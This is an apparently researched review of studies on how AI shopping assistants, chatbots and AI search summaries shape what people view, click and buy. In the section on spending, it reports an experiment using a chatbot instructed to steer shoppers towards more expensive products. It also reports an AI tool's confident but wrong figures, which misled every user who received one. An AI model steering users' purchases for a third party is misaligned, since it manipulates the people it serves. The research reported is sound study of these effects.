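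All of these outcomes are ratings of an imaginary purchase, and the reversed summaries were more one-sided than Amazon's usually are. The finding about order is still fairly strong, because each person was randomly assigned which source to read first. It is less certain that a half-point change on a five-point scale would often change what someone buys.

### Related experiments with people

A short search found no experiment that shuffled all the options in a chatbot's answer and recorded which ones people chose. Such experiments may exist, but several studies that seem relevant test something else.

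*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) comes closest to testing how order affects people's choices from AI recommendations. It mainly tests AI agents that shop on a user's behalf, but it includes a group of people who made the same kind of choice without an assistant's recommendation. An option's position changed how often these people chose it by 4 percentage points, and a lower price changed it by 9.4 points, but neither effect was statistically significant. Since price almost certainly matters to shoppers, the test was probably too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of order.

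In *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), people chose from items ranked by a language model, either by general relevance or to suit a profile of the user. This is close to what a real assistant does, but it makes the effect of position hard to isolate, because people may pick the first item because it is first or because the model ranked the items well.

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) varied the wording of options in a chatbot conversation. Describing an option as the status quo generally made people more likely to choose it, but had no measurable effect on a choice between investments. The effect of a chatbot's presentation can therefore vary widely between decisions, so the e-book results may not apply to every kind of purchase.

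Zac and Gal report in ProMarket that people spent more when they shopped with conversational AI, but their experiment compared whole ways of shopping and did not vary order alone. Researchers have tested shuffled options much more often on AI shoppers than on people. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), for example, an AI agent picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. This is evidence of order bias in the model, and people may behave differently.

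### An experiment that would isolate position

Suppose a runner asks a chatbot for a watch. The system finds five suitable watches, A to E, and writes a description of each before putting them in random order. Every runner with the same request sees the same five descriptions. If 42% of runners choose watch A when it comes first and 33% choose it when it comes anywhere else, coming first raises watch A's share by 9 percentage points. Averaging this difference over all five watches gives the overall effect of coming first.

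Each description would have to make sense in any position, so it could not compare a watch with "the first one". It also could not carry a label such as "Best overall", because the label would itself be a recommendation. These limits would make the answer a little less natural than a real assistant's. A second version of the experiment could have the model write a new answer for each random order. This would measure the combined effect of order and any changes in wording that the order causes.

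If first place raised a watch's share of choices from 20% to 24%, the experiment would need about 820 people making one choice each to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Comparing the effect between groups would take more people.

Comparing groups of runners could help explain why position matters. Telling half the runners that the order is random would test whether people treat first place as a recommendation. Showing all five watches on one screen to some runners and in a carousel to others would test whether the effort of swiping matters. In another group, the model could praise one watch placed at random from first to fifth. This would show whether the effect of persuasive wording depends on the watch being listed first, which Salvi and colleagues could not test.

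The researchers could also measure how often order leads people to a worse choice. They could list the same watch twice, at $200 and $230 from equally reliable sellers, and count how many more people choose the $230 offer when it comes first. Participants would need to spend real money or keep what they chose, since people may take less care over an imaginary purchase.

A runner who dislikes the first watch may be more likely to ask for other suggestions, so the people who see a second list are not a random sample. The main analysis should therefore group everyone by the first order they saw, whether or not they asked for more. The system could also shuffle each later list, and researchers could use the records to check whether asking again makes the original order matter less.

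A spoken version would need its own test. A runner listening to five recommendations can't glance back at the first and may remember the last one best, so coming first could be a disadvantage, particularly if the descriptions are long.

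## Experiments comparing an AI answer with a list of results

Most experiments that compare an AI answer with a list of results change the number of options, which options are shown, and how they are described all at once, so they rarely show which change affected people's choices. Suppose a search page lists ten running watches, and ChatGPT recommends three, with a sentence of praise for each. If the runners who ask ChatGPT spend more, this could be because they had only three watches to choose from, because the three were expensive, or because the praise persuaded them. The results are still useful, because a shop that replaces its search page with a chatbot also makes all of these changes at once.

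### Speed and accuracy

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the simplest comparison, in which each choice had two options and a right answer. The researchers asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and choosing between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space relative to its length. Each person made five such choices, using either a search engine that returned links or an AI tool that replied with text, assigned at random. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and treated every question separately, so people couldn't hold a conversation with it.

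| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People using the AI tool saved time partly by asking for the whole comparison in one query, while people using the search engine tended to ask simpler questions. The small difference in accuracy on the first four pairs could easily be due to chance.

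The researchers had picked the last pair because the tool often got it wrong. It tended to give the cargo space of the 2020 Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller. Of the 51 people using the tool, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None asked about the figure again. Afterwards, people rated the tool's results as no less reliable than the search engine's.

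All 11 people who made four or more queries about the last pair chose correctly, but every answer they received was accurate, so their success doesn't show that checking helped them catch errors. Among people who asked only once, those who pasted in the researchers' question mostly got the wrong figure, while those who rewrote it in their own words tended to get the right one. Their success depended on how they phrased the question, and there is no sign that anyone spotted a mistake.

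These experiments took place in spring 2023. The preprint *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) first reported them, with the same main figures. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current assistants often search the web and link to their sources, so the study is weak evidence of how often current assistants make mistakes. It is better evidence of how people respond to a fluent but wrong answer, though links may make some people more likely to check.

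Searching with a chatbot doesn't always save time. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked residents of New York and New Jersey to search several thousand real events in New York City and pick the one they found most appealing. Some participants had a chance of winning tickets to the event they picked. One group used a simple search box and menus for date and type of event, another used only a chatbot, and a third used the menus with an AI-powered search box. The researchers then asked participants how much the event they picked was worth to them, using a method that rewards honest answers.

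The group that had only the chatbot did worst. They spent 26% more time than the other groups, and people who had both menus and AI valued their chosen event about 22% more than the chatbot group did. Adding AI to the ordinary menus made no significant difference.

The two experiments probably had different results for speed because the tasks were very different. The SUV shoppers had a precise question to paste in. People looking for a night out don't know what is on, so they have to guess what to ask a chatbot for, whereas a menu shows them the categories. Chatbot users often searched too narrowly or asked for kinds of events that weren't in the catalogue. People who wanted a particular artist, venue or team did as well with the chatbot as with the menus.

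Allu and Kagan also tried three OpenAI models, from gpt-4.1-mini to gpt-5.4, and the choice of model made no significant difference. This suggests that a better model wouldn't fix the problem if users still faced an empty text box. Similarly, a runner shopping for a watch may not ask about battery life if she doesn't realise that it varies, and she may not learn this from an answer that recommends three watches for their looks.

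### Marking uncertain answers

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check the AI's answers. They had 120 people use an AI tool for the same kind of task, with three pairs of SUVs. One group saw plain text, a second saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable measurements highlighted in green.

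On the final pair of cars, which the researchers had again chosen to be difficult, 26% of people who saw plain text picked the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. The highlighting helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for the full comparison in their first query about this pair, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question. Across the two highlighted groups, 31 people started with the full comparison, and 15 of them asked a meaningful follow-up question.

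The conditions favoured the highlighting, though. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair, so people who asked again got reliable information, whereas a real assistant might repeat its mistake. The model also had to assign the error a low probability, because this kind of highlighting can't warn people about errors to which the model assigns a high probability. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of people who saw the highlighting chose the wrong car.

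Uncertainty is harder to mark in a product recommendation than in a cargo measurement, which is either right or wrong. An assistant that recommends three watches may describe each one accurately and still leave out the best one, and highlighting doubtful figures would not reveal the omission.

### Spending without better ratings

Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. They randomly assigned each person to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a customised version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

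People who used AI spent more, and the increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at over €1 on average. The Amazon ratings of what people bought did not differ meaningfully between groups. Zac and Gal conclude in ProMarket that conversational AI "raised prices without improving value" and suggest considering fiduciary-like duties for AI intermediaries.

The €1 figure comes from a chatbot that the researchers had told to steer people, so it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary ChatGPT. Neither the ProMarket article nor the paper's abstract gives separate figures for ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, or confidence intervals for any group. The abstract describes the increase as consistent, but the groups were small, with about 66 people each if they were equal in size. If the standard deviation in spending was €3, groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of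 about €1.50, so a smaller difference could easily have been missed or come from chance.

The ratings are also weak evidence that the extra money bought nothing. Customers may judge a shirt against what they expected for its price, so an €8 shirt and a €14 shirt can both get 4.4 stars even if the more expensive one lasts longer. Buyers may also pay more for a brand they like. The experiment shows that people didn't get better-rated clothes for the extra money, but it doesn't show that they got worse value.

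Zac and Gal offer two explanations for the higher spending. The first is that chatbots recommend different products. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the chatbots shifted attention towards established brands, which often cost more. When the researchers ran large-scale simulations, querying the models without human shoppers, a few well-known brands dominated the top recommendations.

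Showing different products could raise spending without any persuasion. Suppose Amazon shows four best-selling T-shirts at €8, €9, €10 and €11, and a chatbot names four branded ones at €9, €10, €12 and €13. People who pick at random would spend an average of €9.50 from Amazon's list and €11 from the chatbot's. This €1.50 difference would more than explain the increase Zac and Gal found if the true effect were close to €1.

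Their second explanation is wording, which they found was slightly more positive and emotional in systems instructed to steer people. This helps explain the customised ChatGPT's results, but it is less clear that wording matters for the ordinary chatbots. The simulations measure what models recommend, not what people buy, so they can't show how much of the extra spending came from the brands.

People who used AI in this experiment reported lower trust and found the task harder than people who used ordinary search. Allu and Kagan's chatbot users were also less satisfied, both with the search and with the event they chose, but the SUV shoppers strongly preferred the AI tool. People may like AI better for finding facts than for matters of taste, as some earlier research on algorithms would predict. Zac and Gal's results also suggest that doubting an assistant doesn't necessarily keep a user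 from spending more.

### An AI answer above the same results

Many websites put an AI answer above their list of results. The Washington Post tested this design before launching its own AI search, and *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 37,561 readers. From 1 October to 7 November 2024, the newspaper randomly assigned readers to two groups when they first searched its site. One group saw the usual ranked list of articles, and the other saw the same list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

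The researchers compared what the two groups did immediately after each search:

| Next action | Change when an AI answer appeared |
|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | Down 21 percentage points |
| Opened an article cited in the answer | Up 14 points |
| Searched again without opening an article | Up 11 points |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | Down 5 points |
| Left | Almost no change |

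Part of the shift from ordinary results to cited articles comes from how the researchers classified clicks. They counted an article as cited if an AI answer in the same session had already cited it, so a reader who scrolled past the answer and opened that article from the ordinary list would count as opening a cited one. Counting clicks on cited and ordinary results together avoids this problem, and by that measure about seven fewer searches in every 100 led directly to an article. *Straight to the Product* (2026) cites Pew Research Center research which found that people also click links less often when Google shows an AI summary.

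Readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles in total. The newspaper loses little when readers click less on each page, because an extra search on its site leads to another of its own articles or answers. Extra searches on Google could keep people there while the websites below the summary get fewer visits.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI answers narrowed what people read about. They measured each reader's "effective number of topics", which is four for someone who reads equally about four topics and lower if most of that reading is about one of them. The average rose from 4.58 without AI answers to 5.55 with them. The ten most popular topics made up 36.7% of the average reader's reading with AI answers and 40.7% without.

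Much of this increase depends on counting every displayed answer as read. The researchers gave each answer the average mix of topics in the articles it cited. An answer that cited articles about an election, a court case and immigration counted as covering all three, even if the reader stopped after the first sentence. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' topics were no more varied with AI answers than without them.

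The evidence about the whole audience is stronger. As a group, readers who saw AI answers opened articles on a wider range of topics, and more of their reading was about less popular topics. This counts against the fear that AI answers will send everyone to the same few subjects, at least when the answers draw on a single newspaper's archive.

The two groups differed slightly before their first search. The differences were statistically significant when tested together, but adjusting for them barely changed the results. The experiment also covered the US presidential election, but the findings about topics held when the researchers excluded politics.

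These results are more relevant to whether recommendations narrow what people see than to what people buy. A reader can open articles about both the election and football, but a runner who buys a watch normally stops looking for one. A wider range of news topics also doesn't mean more options for a single decision. Over a month, an assistant could recommend watches, tents and running shoes to the same person but name only one brand each time.

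The list also stayed on the page, so anyone who found the AI answer unhelpful could scroll down, just as Allu and Kagan's participants with menus could ignore the AI search box. In both experiments, people with AI still had a working search page, and they didn't end up seeing or choosing from less. Replacing the page removes that alternative, and the chatbot without menus left people with events they valued less.

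### How many options people want

Before AI assistants became common, researchers had often found that too many options put people off choosing, an effect called choice overload. In a 2013 study of travel products, people became more likely to choose nothing once they had more than 22 options. Reviews of the research have found that the effect occurs only in some circumstances. A long list is also more likely to contain what someone wants.

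Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Decisions with ChatGPT* that people responded well even to 60 recommendations from ChatGPT, but this did not hold in the same way when the recommendations came from a person. The researchers attribute the difference to perceived accuracy, since people expect ChatGPT to tailor its suggestions. In the last of their five studies, people generally preferred ChatGPT to a human recommender, especially when there were many options.

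These studies are now mainly of historical interest. They appeared when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and some people may have been impressed that a chatbot could produce 60 suggestions at all. The studies also focused on satisfaction and on how likely people said they were to buy. Someone can be pleased with a list of 60 hotels because it seems complete, but only look at four of them.

Allu and Kagan (2026) observed that chatbot users put effort into writing queries and waiting for answers, then often picked one of the first suggestions without examining the rest. People who chose from near the top tended to place less value on the event they chose. This is only a correlation, and people who care less about their choice may also scroll less. But it suggests that a longer answer won't help much if users have run out of patience by the time it arrives.

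More recent evidence about what people want from a shopping assistant is limited. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 40 people shopped with Rufus, Amazon's assistant. Many praised how quickly it found relevant products, and one liked that it was "showing me a list of many things". They often asked Rufus about alternatives before choosing. This suggests that some shoppers want to compare products, though the study didn't test whether they would have preferred three options to ten.

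Advice to designers tends to favour fewer options. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends against offering too many, because people have to evaluate each one. It also recommends offering different kinds of options, listing the most likely one first and, where appropriate, selecting it by default. This ordering and default are sensible if the system ranks the options well, but if it doesn't, they make a poor first option harder to notice.

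The best number of options depends on how well the assistant chooses. Suppose one of ten watches suits a runner best. Three watches picked at random will include it 30% of the time. If an assistant that knows her needs includes it in its three 80% of the time, she loses little by seeing the short list and doesn't have to read about the other seven. She may gain even more if she would have looked at only the first three watches in the full list anyway. But the assistant's success rate depends on what she tells it, and the event experiment showed that people often leave out things they would have recognised if they had seen them listed.

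### Separating number, selection and wording

The experiments differ in how much they changed at once:

| Experiment | Number of options | Which options | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | Same two cars | Same | Links or an AI answer |
| Allu and Kagan | Depended on the search | Same catalogue, but different searches | Chatbot added text |
| Zac and Gal | Not fixed | Different | Different |
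| Lee and colleagues | Same list, plus up to five cited articles | Same archive | AI answer added |

Giving both groups the same catalogue doesn't guarantee that they see the same options. Allu and Kagan checked that identical queries returned identical events whichever interface people used. But using a chatbot led people to type different queries, so they saw different events.

Wording is the easiest part to isolate, because researchers can keep the options the same and change only the advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one clearly better than the other. The share of people choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Telling people that a bank provided the chatbot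 and had an interest in their choice did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

The funds and their number stayed the same, so the advice must account for the result. Salvi and colleagues likewise found that persuasive wording had a large effect when the promoted book stayed in first place. But advice combines a recommendation with reasons for it. An experiment could separate their effects by having the chatbot tell some people only which fund to pick and give others the reasons as well.

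Separating all three changes would take more groups. Suppose researchers want to know why runners spend more with an assistant than with a search page. They could compare four groups:

| Group | What runners see | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | Ten watches with neutral descriptions | $250 |
| Random short list | Three of the ten, picked at random, with the same descriptions | $250 |
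| Assistant's selection | The three watches the assistant would pick, with the same descriptions | $275 |
| Assistant's answer | Those three watches in the assistant's own words | $290 |

In this invented example, the assistant raises spending by $40. Shortening the list accounts for none of the increase, the choice of watches for $25, and the wording for $15. A regulator worried about overspending would gain more from checking which watches the assistant picks than from requiring longer answers. Researchers would also need to measure how well the watches suit their buyers, because a random short list could leave average spending unchanged but give many runners a worse watch.

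The researchers would shuffle the watches within each group to keep position from adding another difference. They would also have to test the assistant's wording on the full list of ten, because the three effects may not simply add together. Praise for one watch might add $15 when a runner can compare it with only two others, and much less when the runner can see nine others.

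## Browsing records and surveys of what people do after an AI answer

Browsing records show what people do after AI answers they asked for themselves, when they may really be about to buy something. But researchers don't assign those answers at random, as they would in an experiment, so people who receive a recommendation may already differ from people who don't.

### How a panel connects an answer to later browsing

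A panel is a group of people who let a company record what they do online. Iannelli and Ai used a panel in two English-speaking markets. It records both the web pages people open and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so they can see that a runner asked for a watch, that the answer named Garmin, and that she searched Google for "Garmin" two days later. Garmin's own records would show only a visitor arriving from Google.

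Suppose an assistant recommends Garmin to the runner on 29 October. The researchers check whether she searches for Garmin, visits its website or opens a Garmin page at a retailer in the next seven days. They check the same three things in the weeks beginning 15, 8 and 1 October, which are 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer. The estimated effect on searches is the share of everyone given a recommendation who searched in the week after the answer, minus the average share who did so in the three earlier weeks.

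This comparison removes lasting differences between people, because someone who looks up running watches all the time does so in the earlier weeks of October too. But the comparison can't account for a change just before the question. The runner may have asked ChatGPT about watches because they signed up for a marathon on 28 October, and may have been about to look up Garmin anyway.

### Searches and visits after a brand recommendation

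Visits to a brand's website were already 1.68 percentage points above their usual level in the three days before an answer mentioned the brand, because many mentions concern brands that people already use. Iannelli and Ai therefore focused on people who had not searched for the brand, visited its site or viewed it at a retailer in the past week. The table shows recommendations ("consider the Garmin Forerunner") and passing mentions ("you can use Samsung Pay") separately.

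| What people did within seven days | Earlier weeks | After the answer | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After a recommendation** | | | |
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points |
| Visited the brand's site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points |
| Opened its page at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 point |
| **After a passing mention** | | | |
| Searched for the brand | 2.5% | 4.3% | 1.8 points |
| Visited the brand's site | 2.7% | 3.8% | 1.1 points |
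| Opened its page at a retailer | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.3 points |

The 95% confidence intervals for recommendations run from 3.1 to 5.5 points for searches, 1.4 to 3.5 for site visits and 0.3 to 1.7 for retailer pages. About 93% of people did not search for the brand within a week of a recommendation. Some of them may have bought it in a shop or used an app, neither of which the panel records.

The best evidence that the recommendation mattered is that searches rose by 4.4 points for recommended brands but by only 0.6 points for brands in the same category that the answer didn't name. If the runner had simply become more interested in watches, she should also have searched more for the brands her answer left out. Searches also rose by 3.4 points for brands that the user hadn't mentioned before the assistant did.

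In another check, Iannelli and Ai required 28 days without brand contact instead of seven, and the rise in searches grew to 5.4 points. This check is weaker than it looks because all three comparison weeks then fall within those 28 days, making the baseline zero by construction. The result is therefore just the share of people who searched afterwards.

The rise in searches was much larger for ChatGPT (6.6 points) than for Gemini (1.5 points). This seems to reflect who uses each assistant, because people who used both showed no significant difference. In April 2026, after ChatGPT had begun mentioning fantasy creatures in unrelated answers, its users searched for the creatures about three times as often as Gemini's users did. This supports the same explanation, since ChatGPT's users are probably more inclined to look up what a chatbot mentions, including watches.

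A new interest in a particular brand could still explain part of the rise. If a friend praised Garmin's battery life, the runner might ask for a watch with long battery life, get a recommendation for Garmin, and search for it because of the friend rather than the assistant. Only an experiment that randomly varied which brand the assistant named could rule this out.

The researchers work for Scrunch AI, which sells analyses based on this kind of measurement and so benefits if brands believe that assistants influence shoppers. The company withholds the size of the panel as commercially sensitive, though the published intervals give some idea of how precise the results are.

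### The order in which an answer mentions brands

Iannelli and Ai also compared brands by the order in which they first appeared in the answer. Searches rose by 2.1 points for the first brand, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for the third or later. They conclude that "being named at all, not where in the list," changes behaviour.

The figures can't support a conclusion that strong because they pool all mentions, and fewer than one in ten was a recommendation. Suppose a passing mention raises searches by 1.8 points in any position, while a recommendation raises them by 6 points in first place and 3 points lower down. If one mention in ten is a recommendation, the average rise would be 2.2 points for first place and 1.9 for later places. First place would double the effect of a recommendation, yet the pooled figures would differ by only 0.3 points. The study gives no confidence intervals by position,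 and the interval for all positions combined is about 1.6 to 2.5 points, so a difference this small would be easy to miss.

The outcome measured is also searching for a brand, which isn't the same as choosing it. A runner who reads "Garmin, Coros or Polar" might search for all three and then buy the Garmin because the assistant put it first. She might search less for the first brand if the assistant tends to start with one she already knows. So people could search for each brand equally and still choose the first more often, as readers did with books in the carousel experiment.

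Nobody randomized the order of the brands, either. Only answers that name at least three brands have a third one, and people who receive such answers may be comparing options and searching more in general. If so, their extra searches could hide a disadvantage of being listed third.

The result does count against a very large position effect on searches. If people usually stopped at the first acceptable brand, as in the cascade model, brands further down the answer should get far fewer searches, and there is no sign of that. An answer of a few sentences is short enough for most people to read to the end.

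### Visits to the product an answer named

*Straight to the Product*, the same researchers' second study, follows people to individual products at twenty large online retailers. Its main period runs from July to October 2026. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the product pages each person opened showed a product from the answer. The main group is people who had not visited the store in the previous week and received an answer in which the assistant was the first to name the store.

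After answers that named a specific product, visits to that product within a day rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers, and searches for its name rose from 0.4 to 9.3 per 100. The increase in visits is about a hundredfold mainly because hardly anyone opens the page of one particular watch on an ordinary day. About 98 of every 100 answers were followed by no visit to the named product at that store within a day.

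The study's 44% figure is much higher because it leaves out most of those answers. People opened any product page at the named store after only 4.7 of every 100 answers. On 44% of the days when they did, at least one page showed a product from their answer, which gives the 2.07. The 44% therefore describes people who had already gone shopping at the store, and doesn't mean that 44% of people follow an assistant's recommendation.

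To see how much of this was coincidence, the researchers compared the pages each shopper opened with an answer given to someone else. That answer named the same store in the same month, in response to a similar request in the same product category. The match rate fell to 1.5%. If people were just opening the pages for a store's popular watches, someone else's answer about watches should have matched far more often.

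The pattern also held in data from February to June 2026, with a match rate of 42% compared with 1.2% for swapped answers. The researchers fixed their plan for the main analyses before extracting that data. They chose the main group only after seeing their first results, which can exaggerate an effect. However, store visits rose less in this group (5.1 points) than across all answers in which the assistant named the store (10.5 points). A person checked a sample of the model's judgements without knowing which pages came after an answer, and confirmed 93% of the matches among pages that came after one.

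Together, these findings are good evidence that an answer influences which product people look at. They don't show what people bought, because the panel records page views, not orders.

### One product or several

The researchers did not detect a difference in how often people visited a named product after answers that named one product and after answers that named several. At first sight, this suggests that the number of recommendations doesn't matter.

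The number of products in an answer may matter a great deal to sellers. A visit to any product in the answer counts, so if both kinds of answer lead to two visits per 100 answers, a watch that appears alone gets both visits, while one that shares the answer with three others gets half a visit on average. Equal visit rates would make sense if people visit a store mainly because they need a watch, and the answer then determines which watches they look at.

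The comparison between one product and several could also easily have missed a real difference of half a point, a quarter of the whole rise, if it was about as precise as the comparison for prices. Answers that quoted a price led to 0.93 points more visits than answers without one, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.63. People who got a single product may also have asked a narrower question or been closer to buying, so the study can't show what would happen if an assistant cut the same runner's list from four watches to one.

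### Visits and purchases through ChatGPT's links

*Straight to the Product* found that 54% of store visits in the day after an AI recommendation followed a web search, while 11% came through the assistant's link. Of the searches people made just before their first visit, 28% named a product from the assistant's answer, compared with 1% in earlier weeks. Stores record the visits that follow a search as ordinary search traffic.

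Purchase data come mostly from the minority who click a link in an AI answer. Kaiser and Schulze (2026), in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, analysed a year of records from 973 shopping sites, including more than 50,000 purchases that followed a click from ChatGPT. Visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than visitors from paid social media advertising, but less likely than visitors from every other established channel. PPC Land reported that in an earlier version of the paper, visitors from ordinary search results were about 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT. Visitors from affiliate links, which earn the referring website a commission, were 86% more likely.

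ChatGPT accounted for about 0.2% of visits to these sites between August 2024 and July 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT, LLM referrals convert worse than Google Search*. That share is probably out of date, because ChatGPT only began showing product cards in April 2025. It also excludes visits from people who read an answer and then searched Google for the product's name.

The people who click may not be typical either. In the panel, shoppers who had not visited a store in the past week used the link for 27% of their first arrivals, compared with 12% for recent visitors. People new to a store may be less ready to buy from it, however good the recommendation. The low purchase rate is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive ChatGPT's answers are.

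### Clicks below an AI Overview

When Google shows an AI Overview, the ranked list of results stays on the page and people can still open the sources. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. People clicked a source cited in the Overview on only about 1% of visits. Users ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one.

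The comparison mixes the effect of the Overview with the effect of the search itself. Google showed Overviews more often for long searches and for questions. Someone who types "Garmin store" needs a website, but someone who types "how long does a watch battery last" may need only one sentence, and would probably click less often even without an Overview. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length of each search, whether it began with a question word and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. The difference remained significant, but two searches can match on all three features and still differ in what the person wants, and the researchers make no causal claim.

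They also collected the search pages on 10 and 11 April 2025 for searches that people had made in March, so some people may have seen an Overview that was gone by April, or seen no Overview where one had appeared by April.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

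| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid results, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The table covers only searches for which Google had produced an Overview, so both columns contain the same kinds of search. The Overview reduced clicks by about 38%. On searches without an Overview, where the extension had nothing to remove, the groups clicked at nearly the same rate, so it is unlikely that some other effect of the extension or a difference between the groups caused the result. In ProMarket, the two researchers report a reduction of 39.8% from a later version of the analysis.

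Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page. Hiding one there raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. The first ordinary result gained the most, going from 0.12 to 0.23 clicks. The difference between top and lower Overviews may not be entirely due to position, because Google decided where each one went. It may have placed Overviews lower when people seemed to want a particular website, and those people might have ignored an Overview anywhere on the page.

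The evidence is weaker for shopping. PPC Land reports that, in the revised version, the reduction was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. For searches by people trying to buy or do something, 12% of the total, the estimated effect was not distinguishable from zero. That group was small and the estimate was noisy, so there may be no effect, or the study may have failed to detect one. A search such as "best running watch" could fall into either category.

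People were equally satisfied with Google and found it equally easy to get information whether or not they saw Overviews. They also made about the same number of searches, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that Overviews increased searches by around 20%. On The Washington Post's site, by contrast, Lee and colleagues found that AI answers led readers to search considerably more.

Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode for every search. Those who stayed clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people with ordinary Google pages, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale. But many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around AI Mode, so those who stayed were no longer a random sample. They also hadn't chosen to use AI Mode, unlike most of its users.

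The experiment measured which pages people opened, not what they decided. Someone who reads only the Overview might choose the same watch as someone who opens three reviews, but she depends more on Google's summary being right.

### What shoppers say they do

In surveys, few people say they buy a product as soon as an AI assistant recommends it. Modern Retail's *AI boosts discovery but reviews still seal the deal, new research shows* reports on a survey by Feedvisor, which sells software to online retailers. In it, 5% of respondents said they buy immediately, and the rest said they check other platforms first. A study by Product.ai found that 43% of online shoppers in the US had used an AI assistant to research a purchase in the past 90 days, and that 86% of those who use AI check its recommendation against another source before buying, according to Business Journal Daily.

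PartnerCentric, a marketing agency, asked in its survey what people do after AI suggests a product. The most common answer was checking reviews (33%), followed by comparing prices (22.3%) and searching Amazon or another retailer (18.8%). Another 14.8% said they visit the brand's website, and 7.6% said they look for videos or posts about the product by online creators.

Other surveys suggest that the advice still changes what people buy. Envision Horizons, also a marketing agency, surveyed 1,035 American adults in February 2026. Half of those who shop with AI (50.1%) said that a recommendation had at least sometimes led them to switch from a brand they normally buy, according to EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility*. A similar share (50.9%) said they had decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns about it. That figure could include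 people who did so only once in a year, and only 12.1% said it happens often.

Rejected suggestions are harder to interpret. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports, without naming a sponsor for the research, that shoppers reject about six in ten of the products AI assistants suggest. But a runner who buys one watch from a list of five has rejected 80% of the suggestions and may still be happy with the list. *7 in 10 consumers give up on AI shopping tools* (Home of Direct Commerce) describes a survey of 2,000 people in the UK and the US that is more informative about bad recommendations. Among those who had received irrelevant suggestions, 69% had given up on an assistant and searched elsewhere. Nosto, which sells shopping technology to retailers, paid for the survey.

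People are also more willing to let AI shorten a list than to let it buy. In a January 2026 survey of 322 Americans by the research firm Gartner (2026), 31% would let AI narrow their choices of household supplies and 28% their choices of electronics. In a separate survey by Prosper Insights & Analytics, cited by Modern Retail, only 7.3% would let an AI agent buy clothes for them. Someone who wants to buy a shirt herself can still take AI's advice about which one is good. A public relations executive quoted in the same article concludes that such people won't take that advice, but this doesn't follow from their unwillingness to let AI buy for them.

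Both the browsing records and the surveys show that most people look further before they buy, if they buy at all. The browsing records are less clear about how much people check, because a runner who types the name of the recommended watch into Google may be looking for reviews or just using the search box to reach the store. When people visited a store after a recommendation, they viewed two or more products on 31.4% of visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits.

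Reading reviews of the recommended watch won't reveal a better one that the assistant left out, but some shoppers use the recommendation as a starting point and look at other products too. In the panel, views of products that the answer had not named rose from 1.4 to at least 2.6 per 100 answers.

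## Tests of what AI models put first

A runner who buys the first watch in an answer is relying on the assistant to have had a good reason for putting it there. One way to check is to compare AI recommendations with independent product tests. CHOICE, an Australian consumer organisation with its own accredited laboratory, did this and found that chatbots suggested poorly performing appliances and potentially dangerous items, according to CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*

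Many products have no laboratory results, though, and two runners may reasonably want different watches. Researchers therefore often test only whether a model's choice changes when it receives the same options in a different order. If the choice changes, it can't depend on merit alone.

### The shuffle test

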